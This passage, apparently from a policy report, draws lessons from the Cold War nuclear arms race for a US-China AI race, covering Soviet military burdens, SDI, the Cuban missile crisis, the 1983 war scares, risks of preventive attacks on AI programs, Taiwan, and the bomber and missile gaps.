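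Harrison has not settled the question. In 2003 he presented a Soviet document from 1982 whose figures for the late 1970s were much higher than any previous estimate, but he could not be sure it was authentic. He later studied the decision to publish the 1989 figures, and in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths* he judges that they were "probably better than a half-truth". Taken literally, that would put the true burden between 9 and 18 percent. A range of 12 to 17 percent fits most of the evidence.

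Only part of this spending was nuclear. If the Soviet Union spent 29 percent of its military budget on nuclear weapons, as the United States did, they cost it about 4 percent of output, compared with about 2 percent for the United States. The Soviet figure is only an illustration, because nobody has done a comparable audit of the Soviet program. Soviet military spending may also have hurt the civilian economy more than its share of output suggests. The CIA still believed that defense took less than 8 percent of Soviet output when its paper *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* estimated that defense took 20 to 30 percent of the country's machinery, which Soviet factories needed to modernize.

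The United States may not have forced this burden on the Soviet Union. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) asked why the military budget had kept growing for two decades while the economy slowed. He doubted that foreign threats explained much of the growth and attributed it mainly to the leaders' own priorities. If he was right, American restraint would have saved the Soviet Union less money than one might expect, and American racing did less to exhaust the country. Soviet leaders also may not have known how much they were spending. According to a Hoover Institution account, when they argued in the late 1980s about publishing the defense budget, one question was whether they had access to the secrets themselves.

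### The case that racing paid

*Atomic Audit* gives the cost of the US nuclear arsenal but not of the conventional forces the country might otherwise have needed. Jack Mendelsohn, who admired the book, raised this objection in "Nuclear Reckoning," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argued that countering the Soviet Union with conventional forces alone would have cost the United States and its allies considerably more. They were unwilling to match the Soviet army tank for tank, and nuclear weapons freed money for rebuilding Europe.

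Schwartz doubts there were any savings, because the United States built large nuclear and conventional arsenals. It spent about two and a half times as much on conventional forces as on nuclear ones. The Army also found that battlefield nuclear weapons needed large crews and heavy security. Its war games showed that, against an enemy with similar weapons, it would need more reserves and doctors, since a single explosion could kill or injure hundreds or thousands of soldiers. Mendelsohn could still be right that having no nuclear weapons would have cost more. But the alternative to racing was a smaller arsenal, so his argument supports a race only if a smaller arsenal could not have protected Europe.

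Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a promise to defend West Germany with nuclear weapons meant risking a nuclear attack on the United States. Many American officials thought a lead in nuclear forces would make the promise more believable. Their allies sometimes pressed them to build more. In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, the political scientist Jasen Castillo writes that Carter administration officials first decided that the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Europe, did not pose a threat because NATO had other nuclear forces to counter it. The West Germans persuaded them to respond anyway. Castillo suspects that the two superpowers would still have competed, but much less intensely, if the United States had not promised to protect Europe.

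The need to reassure allies is the best argument for spending more than Burke's submarines would have cost. Western Europe was extremely valuable to the United States, and frightened allies might have made terms with Moscow or built more bombs of their own. But it is hard to say how many warheads it took to reassure them. The United States already had enough weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, but the missiles deployed in response to the SS-20 were politically useful because they stood on European soil.

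In *The Twilight Struggle*, the historian Hal Brands treats the nuclear competition as one part of a winning strategy against the Soviet Union and draws lessons from it for rivalry with China and Russia, as H-Diplo's *Review Essay 447* describes. On this view, a country races well if it competes where it is strong and makes its rival spend more than it does. Suppose an American weapon costs $10 billion and the Soviet response costs $15 billion. If the Soviet economy is half the size of the American one, the response takes three times as large a share of its economy. American bombers are a common example, because the Soviet Union spent enormous sums on air defenses along its long borders.

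Soviet air defenses were expensive, so The New Republic's *The Disastrous Return of Cold War Strategy* goes too far in claiming that attempts to make rivals "pay exorbitantly" have never worked. However, the United States also overspent on air defenses. It spent more than $400 billion, much of it after learning that the Soviet bomber force posed no large-scale threat. The Soviet Union had imposed a huge cost on its rival at very little expense, apparently without meaning to.

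Brendan Green makes the most detailed case that the arms race was worth its cost even though neither side could have won a nuclear war. In his reply to the reviewers in Mahnken's roundtable, he lists four peacetime benefits of competing: it can discourage a rival from starting a crisis, reassure allies, push the rival into spending on things it does badly, and lead it to make quiet diplomatic concessions. A state can get these benefits without being able to win a war, as long as it makes its rival less sure that enough of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike.

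According to Green, American leaders knew they would struggle to fund a race in numbers but could count on better technology. They therefore used treaties to cap the number of weapons while leaving themselves free to build more accurate missiles and quieter submarines. This seems to have partly worked. American ships, aircraft and submarines became so good at tracking Soviet missile submarines that the Soviet navy moved many of them back toward its own coast. Scott Sagan, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that this gave the United States more warning of an attack. In Talmadge and colleagues, Glaser disagrees with much of Green's argument but accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than outside experts had realized, and that Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about their future ability to retaliate.

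But it is unclear what the United States gained from Soviet leaders' worry. Fiona Cunningham, a reviewer in the same collection, found little sign that American leaders had worked out how a better arsenal would make Moscow back down while Soviet missiles could still destroy American cities. Green maintains that the competition brought benefits, which policymakers judged worth the cost, and that American advances in weapons technology made a political difference in Moscow. The best evidence for that last claim would be Soviet records showing that an American advantage had changed a decision there.

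Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, also accuses Green of arguing against a straw man. Glaser does not go that far. He credits Green with describing the opposing view carefully but thinks Green overstates it in one respect, because people who believed in mutual vulnerability never thought the United States could ignore a Soviet buildup. They supported replacing aging forces and protecting them from new threats, for instance by putting cruise missiles on bombers that could no longer be relied on to get past Soviet defenses. Some of the spending Green describes therefore maintained a secure deterrent, which a country committed to restraint would also have had to pay for.

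Cunningham points to China as a country that did not race. While the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, China kept a small force meant only for retaliation, apparently because its leaders saw little value in matching them. China survived the Cold War, and its economy then grew faster than either superpower's. The United States may not have been able to do the same, since it had distant allies to protect and China did not. China has expanded its arsenal rapidly since about 2020, which suggests that its leaders no longer consider a small force sufficient.

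### Did the Reagan build-up break the Soviet Union?

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. Its official name was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but most people called it Star Wars. Reagan was already raising military spending sharply, and many Americans believe that the two together bankrupted the Soviet Union or frightened its leaders into giving up. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long thought the program played some role in the Soviet collapse, according to the introduction to his *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

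Harrison describes a simple model of how an arms race could ruin a country. In the model, the Soviet economy had to produce enough consumer goods to keep people loyal and working, enough investment to replace worn-out factories, and enough weapons to deter the United States. As American military spending rose, the Soviet Union needed more weapons. If the economy could not produce enough for all three, at least one need would go unmet.

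Suppose that Soviet output is 100, consumption and investment require at least 80, and deterrence requires 14, which leaves 6 to spare. If output and civilian needs grow by 2 percent a year while American military spending and the Soviet cost of deterrence grow by 3 percent, Soviet output can no longer cover both civilian needs and deterrence after about 37 years. But if the United States suddenly raises its military spending by half and the Soviet Union has to match the increase, deterrence immediately requires 21 when only 20 is available. Admirers of the Reagan build-up believe that roughly this happened.

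This account has several problems. Countries can stretch such limits a long way. Harrison notes that Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 despite heavy bombing and falling living standards. There is also little sign that the Soviet Union tried to match Reagan's buildup. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that Soviet military spending grew by 3 percent in 1988, about the same rate as before. When the burden became too great, Gorbachev reduced what he thought deterrence required. The economy began to collapse in 1990, after he had made that choice, so Harrison concludes that the timing does not fit the model. The timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because by one Soviet account military spending peaked only in 1988–89, and civilians had hardly begun to benefit from the cuts.

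Most writing on SDI has relied on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by the nuclear weapons expert Pavel Podvig, uses Soviet ones, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party official in charge of the defense industry. It finds that Soviet leaders condemned the plan immediately but did little about it at first. The commission that ran the defense industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with SDI. A panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

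The Soviet defense industry saw an opportunity and in July 1985 won approval for two large programs, one for missile defenses on the ground and one for weapons in space. On paper they rivaled SDI. But the most expensive projects in them, such as the Moscow missile defense system and a heavy rocket, were already under way, and most of the others never got beyond research. The best-known new effort was a rushed test version of a laser battle station called Skif. By early 1987 the government had canceled most of Skif's experiments for fear of upsetting arms talks. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May because of a software error, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

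Soviet engineers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to respond. After Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on SDI at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat a missile shield. The proposals included faster-burning engines, heat-resistant coatings, rotating missiles that a laser could not easily burn through, decoys, and weapons to destroy the American satellites. One design would have given a large missile eight second stages, so that the defense would face eight targets instead of one soon after launch. Most of these measures used proven technology, and the Soviet Union could postpone them until it replaced its missiles in the 1990s. Podvig believes these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to drop their objections to SDI in 1987 and go on with arms reductions.

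Podvig concludes that neither SDI nor the Soviet response to it added substantially to the military burden. In his view, the program made arms control harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to keep racing. His evidence on budgets and weapons is strong, but Kataev's papers are a weaker guide to Gorbachev's private fears. SDI clearly mattered to Gorbachev at Reykjavik, where he withdrew far-reaching concessions because Reagan would not limit it. Even so, the argument that SDI could bankrupt the Soviet Union is weak, because the Soviets could respond to it cheaply.

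Podvig agrees that the long-term military burden weighed heavily on the Soviet economy and worried Soviet leaders. It was probably one of Gorbachev's reasons for seeking better relations with the West. But the economy had other serious problems, including inefficient central planning and a sharp fall in 1986 in the price of oil, its main export. Gorbachev's reforms then loosened central planning without creating working markets. He also allowed open criticism of the party, and in 1989 he chose not to use force to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. A more ruthless leader might have kept the state together in greater poverty. North Korea has survived for decades with a military burden that most estimates put above the Soviet one.

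If the arms race helped to end the Soviet Union, it did so mainly through four decades of heavy Soviet spending, much of it on conventional forces and much of it the Soviet leaders' own choice. The United States could have had some of that benefit with a smaller nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union more clearly overspent. It needed a secure deterrent, but building tens of thousands more warheads than that required took machinery and skilled workers from a struggling economy and did nothing to save the state.

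### Could the United States outspend China?

A strategy of exhausting a rival works best when the rival is much poorer. The CIA estimated that Soviet military programs in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, while the United States spent $204 billion. If these sums were 14 percent of Soviet output and 7 percent of American output, the Soviet economy was a little under 60 percent of the size of the American one. Many economists now think it was even smaller.

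China is in a much stronger position. By the International Monetary Fund's figures for 2025, its economy was about 64 percent as large as the American economy at market exchange rates, but about a third larger after adjusting for China's lower prices. The adjustment can greatly change military comparisons, because a country pays its soldiers and most of its arms makers in its own currency. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that the United States outspent Russia on defense by about ten to one at market exchange rates, but by only about four to one after the adjustment.

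China also has far more room to increase its spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent about 1.7 percent of its output on its military in 2024, half the American share. If China spent 14 percent, as the Soviet Union did, its military budget would be about $2.7 trillion a year at market exchange rates, more than two and a half times US military spending in 2024. A long military spending race could therefore strain the United States before it strained China.

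American companies already spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, and the gap has not driven China out of the competition. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, just under 1 percent of American output. Matching that dollar for dollar would cost China about 1.5 percent of its output, a small fraction of the share the Soviet Union spent on its military, and China would recover some of the money through AI's uses in the wider economy. China would also pay less for engineers and electricity, though not for imported chips, which American export controls restrict anyway.

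China does not need to match American spending, because copying advances costs less than making them first. Chinese developers can distill American models and learn from published research. To make China pay more than the United States, American companies would have to stop Chinese rivals from copying their advances, which they have not yet managed to do.

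## How close the arms race came to nuclear war

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but they risked one for more than forty years. That risk was itself a harm to both countries, just as an insurer charges for fire coverage even in years when the house does not burn. Historians disagree about how large the risk was, and about how much of it came from the arms race rather than from a political rivalry that would have existed anyway.

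### Adding up small risks

If the chance of a nuclear war in any one year is *p*, the chance of avoiding one that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of avoiding one for *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one war in those *n* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Forty-two years passed between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the Soviet collapse in 1991. If the risk of nuclear war was 1 percent a year, the chance of one in that time was about 34 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it was about 4 percent. The Harvard Gazette (2007) put the likely deaths in a war over Cuba at 100 million. With that death toll, even the lower risk meant about 4 million expected deaths, and the higher one about 34 million.

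The risk of nuclear war varied from year to year. If the chance of war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 41 years, the total chance was 36 percent, nearly all of it from a single crisis. Any estimate of how dangerous the Cold War was therefore depends mainly on how one judges the few weeks of that crisis.

The arms race accounts for only part of the total risk of nuclear war. If the rivalry alone would have carried a risk of 0.5 percent a year, and the arms race doubled it, the race raised the cumulative risk by 15 percentage points, from 19 percent to 34 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but one can ask whether each close call would have happened with fewer or different weapons.

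### Cuba, 1962

After the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was sure another would follow. He decided to secretly put nuclear missiles on the island. *One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) explains that Khrushchev knew the United States could destroy most of the missiles but reasoned that it could never be certain of destroying them all. He believed Cuba would be safe if one or two bombs could still reach New York.

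On October 16 President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed the missile sites. Most of his advisers at first favored some form of military action. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead and announced it on October 22. An invasion would have met much stronger forces than his advisers realized. The CIA thought there were 10,000 to 12,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000, and it did not know about 35 short-range nuclear weapons meant for use against a landing force. Soviet warheads were on the island from October 4 to December 1, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), and American intelligence never detected them.

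Former officials who met at reunions after the Cold War learned that Soviet commanders in Cuba had been free to fire the short-range weapons without asking Moscow. That was probably true only at first. Soviet orders that became known later show that on October 22, and again on October 27, Moscow forbade commanders to use the weapons without its approval. A commander under American bombardment might not have obeyed.

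On October 27, 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. A local commander had given the order on his own, but Kennedy's advisers assumed it had come from Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed Kennedy to bomb the missile site, and he refused. The same day, another American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory because its pilot had made a navigation error.

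That night Valentin Savitsky, captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. American ships had been dropping practice depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. Sherwin writes that Savitsky loaded the torpedo and came within seconds of launching it. In the National Security Archive's less dramatic account (2022), B-59 surfaced because its batteries had run down, and came up to searchlights, low-flying aircraft and bursts of cannon fire. Savitsky thought the war had started. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signaling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

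American deck logs confirm the chase, the practice depth charges and the surfacing. The evidence for Savitsky's order is much weaker. It comes from sailors who had not witnessed the exchange between Savitsky and Arkhipov and who spoke decades later, when Savitsky was dead. In his only public account, in 1997, Arkhipov suggested that a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons, but he did not describe his own part. The submarine commanders had left the episode out of the report they drafted in December 1962. Sherwin has no doubt that firing the torpedo would have had devastating consequences. It would certainly have killed many American sailors, but Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond.

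The crisis ended on October 28, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He later put the odds that the standoff would have escalated to war at "1 in 3 to even," an estimate that AI Frontiers and many others repeat. The Harvard Gazette attributes nearly the same odds to historians, who may be repeating his estimate. Kennedy's figure was an impression rather than a calculation. The crisis was more dangerous than he realized because he did not know about the battlefield weapons or the nuclear torpedoes, but he also did not know how badly Khrushchev wanted to avoid a war, which reduced the danger. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later judged that the risk had been small because both leaders were cautious.

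Political rivalry explains most of Khrushchev's motive and much of the American reaction. Khrushchev wanted to protect an ally and Soviet prestige. Defense Secretary McNamara said the missiles did "not at all" change the strategic balance, but Kennedy and his advisers still considered them politically intolerable. The arms race mattered too. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, so putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was a cheap way to catch up. The American missiles in Turkey, which Khrushchev took as his model, were part of the American response to Soviet rocket successes in 1957. Above all, both countries had built so many nuclear weapons that they were issuing them to submarine captains and field commanders. A smaller arsenal would not have prevented the dispute over Cuba, but fewer junior officers would have had the means to turn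 it into a nuclear war.

### The two scares of 1983

Relations were again very bad in the autumn of 1983. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. NATO was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could reach Moscow in less than ten minutes. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

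Just after midnight on September 26, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system signaled the launch of an American missile, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect an American attack to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

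The false alarm is well established, but most of the detail about Petrov's decision comes from Petrov, who said he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. It is also unclear what would have happened if he had reported an attack. In 2006 Russian diplomats at the United Nations said one officer could not have started a war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several sources. Radar operators would have found no missiles a few minutes later. Even so, a mistaken report would have reached frightened leaders who believed they had very little time to respond.

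Six weeks later, from November 7 to 11, NATO staff officers practiced procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. They did this every year, but in 1983 they tried new message formats and simulated moving to the highest alert level. Soviet commanders placed nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

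American intelligence officials later disagreed about what had happened. In 1984 CIA analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. A secret 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisers criticized that conclusion and found that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. More recently the historian Simon Miles, who worked in Eastern European archives, has argued that Soviet officers knew Able Archer was an exercise and that there was no war scare. The aircraft alert is good evidence of Soviet caution, but it does not prove that anyone in Moscow expected an attack that week.

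The arms race contributed to these scares more directly than to the Cuban crisis. As each side built faster and more accurate missiles, the other was more tempted to fire its vulnerable land-based missiles before losing them, and had almost no time to find a mistake. So the danger in 1983 depended more on the kinds of weapons the two sides had chosen to build than on how many they had.

### Deterrence or luck

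Many scholars credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the consequences of nuclear war are so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful. There is some support for his view, since the superpowers confronted each other over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East without fighting a war, whereas earlier great powers had often fought over less. Sherwin is very critical of how American officials behaved in 1962, but he thinks war was avoided mainly because Khrushchev did not want one and Kennedy gave him an acceptable way out.

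Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in the American nuclear forces, is much less reassured. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* describes how, on October 25, 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the signal for pilots to take off. They were about to do so in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. Fighters over Wisconsin would not have started a war by themselves. But the alarm was a safety measure, and Sagan uses such cases to argue that extra safeguards also create new ways for a complicated system to fail.

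*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study by the London think tank Chatham House, describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when a government or its forces came close to using nuclear weapons. It found that individuals prevented disaster on several of these occasions by using their own judgment, sometimes against their instructions. Some of the cases came after the Cold War or involved India and Pakistan, so not all 13 were superpower near misses. Benoît Pelopidas, who worked on the study, argues elsewhere that officials and historians are overconfident about how well governments controlled these crises. In his view, they treat the absence of war as proof of control, when the outcome sometimes depended on events nobody controlled.

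The two camps interpret the same incidents differently. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) mentions numerous occasions on which an American or Soviet warning system falsely reported an attack, all of which ended safely. Someone who trusts deterrence can conclude that the checks worked, since several would have had to fail together before anyone launched a missile. If three checks each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But they may not be independent in a crisis, because a captain, his superior and a general who all believe that war has begun are likely to make the same mistake.

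Decades of peace do not settle the argument either. Suppose we start out thinking that a risk of 1 percent a year and a risk of 0.1 percent a year are equally likely. After 42 years without a nuclear war, the probability of the lower risk rises only from 50 percent to about 59 percent. Even that increase may be too large, because only survivors can study the period. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone who might have studied it, historians would find a peaceful record however dangerous the period had been. A nuclear war would have left survivors, so the peace is still some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems.

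Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, complain that governments now behave as if deterrence will work forever, although it is almost certain to fail in the long run. The formula supports this prediction if the annual risk stays above some fixed level, but not if governments keep reducing the risk.

Deterrence and luck probably both mattered. Fear made Kennedy and Khrushchev look for a way out, and luck helped keep their subordinates from starting a war first. Neither explanation does much to justify the race. Kennedy had far more warheads than Khrushchev but still feared the few Soviet ones that might get through, so a much smaller American arsenal would probably have frightened Khrushchev too. The race's additional weapons and shorter warning times also created more opportunities for accidents.

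### Would a state attack a rival's AI program?

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when it would rather fight now than later. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that some leaders may take preventive action if they think AI is about to give a rival a monopoly on power.

Katzke and Futerman explain how such a decision might look reasonable to Chinese leaders. An all-out war would be as bad for China as American domination, but a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, perhaps by cyberattack or with conventional missiles, might not lead to one. Since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, Chinese leaders might gamble that it would hold back. They argue that the United States could race without running this risk only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not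 know how far the Americans had got, or expected to win. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the technology, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players do not face the consequences of a real war, and RAND researchers expect real leaders to be more careful. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

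The nuclear record supports their low estimate. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, but President Truman refused. In 1963 American officials sounded out Moscow about stopping China's nuclear program, by force if necessary. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear sites themselves. Neither country attacked. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But none of the countries they bombed could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States can.

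A preventive attack on AI would also be hard to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is no obvious moment to attack, because intelligence about the other side's progress would be unreliable and AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Rendall and colleagues add that many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

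Chinese leaders might also have better options than attacking. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they could let American companies go first, steal or copy the results, and try to put the technology to better use. An attack would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control or exploit a system that a private company had built.

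These reasons for doubt depend on what leaders believe, which can change quickly. The newsletter *Import AI 430* concludes from the RAND work that convincing policymakers that AI will transform the world could make a preventive attack more likely. The risk depends less on whether AI can bring a decisive advantage than on whether a frightened government believes it can. Mueller compares the position Chinese leaders might face to that of Japan's leaders in 1941, who attacked a much stronger country because they thought the alternative was worse.

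Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI project, as Kennedy did to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The comparison is alarming because Kennedy took that risk over missiles that his defense secretary thought made no military difference. But he chose a blockade over an air strike. A government that feared a rival's AI might likewise begin with an ultimatum, sabotage or a cyberattack, any of which could escalate.

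The dangerous phase of an AI race may be much shorter than the Cold War. At a risk of 1 percent a year, five years add up to about 5 percent, though the risk would probably rise as one side seemed about to succeed. Patell and Guest note that a frightened rival needs to trust American restraint only until its own position improves. The United States can also discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends building an AI industry that could survive disruption, regardless of who is ahead. Spare capacity and protected data centers threaten China far less than a new weapon would.

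### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, with or without an AI race. China claims the island, and the United States arms it and might defend it. Taiwanese factories also make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American companies use to train AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

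The chips' effect on China's decisions is harder to predict. A war would probably stop production, which gives Beijing a reason to keep the peace as long as Chinese companies depend on Taiwanese factories. American export controls weaken that reason, because the less China can buy from Taiwan, the less it would lose if the factories closed. The United States could lose much of its lead in computing power. A Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind might see that as an advantage of a war it already had other reasons to consider.

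AI companies could also become targets in a war over something else. Mueller points out that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to give in. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, but thinks better targeting could help China knock out American forces in the region early in an attack. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to shoot. Taiwan could produce such a crisis, as Cuba did in 1962, even if neither government decided to go to war over AI.

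## Racing against an overestimated rival

Fear of a rival justifies racing only if the rival is about as dangerous as it seems. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States sped up three weapons programs to beat foreign efforts that were far smaller than Americans believed. Several writers think the United States is now making the same mistake about China and AI.

### The German bomb project

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The news alarmed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had tried to keep the idea secret. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about German nuclear research and urged an American program. He went through Einstein partly because Roosevelt knew who Einstein was, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science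 & Politics of Leo Szilard*. Roosevelt approved a bomb program in October 1941.

Szilard and his colleagues knew very little about what the Germans were doing. They reasoned that Germany had excellent physicists, a head start and a leader who would use the bomb. But in June 1942 the German government decided against a crash program. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the government needed the workers and materials elsewhere. German physicists kept working on a small reactor, but it never sustained a chain reaction, while an American reactor did so in December 1942.

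Allied investigators learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb in late 1944, when they captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project was enormous, with spending that peaked at about 0.4 percent of American output. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left because there was no German bomb to deter, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why. The others finished the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

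The refugees who raised the alarm had little to gain from exaggerating it, but the Manhattan Project's managers had more reason to keep going. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

Fear of Germany probably brought the bomb forward by several years, because the spending it required would have been hard to justify in peacetime. If the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953, the superpowers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. But British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so another country might have built one first. Overestimating Germany's bomb program therefore does not show that the United States would have been better off without the Manhattan Project.

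### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force displayed a new long-range bomber, the M-4, at an air show near Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. American observers thought they saw at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. Analysts then overestimated how fast Soviet factories were building bombers and forecast a fleet of hundreds. The Soviet Union built only 93 M-4s, which could not reach the United States and return.

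Photographs from the U-2 spy plane, which began flying over Soviet air bases in July 1956, showed that the United States had overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. By then, fear of a "bomber gap" had helped the Air Force and its supporters in Congress win about $900 million extra. The American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500 aircraft, although the Air Force had ordered many of them before the scare.

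A bigger scare followed in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. In December the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash program, according to a historical essay by the CIA (1975). A later estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, compared several possible Soviet programs. Soviet planners under the faster of the two largest programs could be confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in one salvo, which would have taken away much of the American second strike.

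US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's 1960 forecasts. By June 1961 the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. A September CIA memorandum, now in the State Department archive, called that "probably too high". The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 later in September, although the Air Force dissented.

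| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet launchers in 1961 | Soviet launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

In September 1961, US intelligence lowered its estimate of the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles, drawing on satellite photographs, intercepted communications and spies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, put the true number at four, all at one site in northern Russia, when the United States had about 40.

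The Air Force, which operated the American bombers and long-range land missiles, gave the highest estimate each time. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, which was closest to the truth. John Kennedy also made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But many people sincerely believed in the gap. Ellsberg and another young analyst declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

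Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimate. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The bluff won him some prestige but gave the United States a reason to build missiles that the Soviet Union then had to match. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. The Kennedy administration settled on much of this force when it already knew that the missile gap did not exist. Defense Secretary McNamara admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

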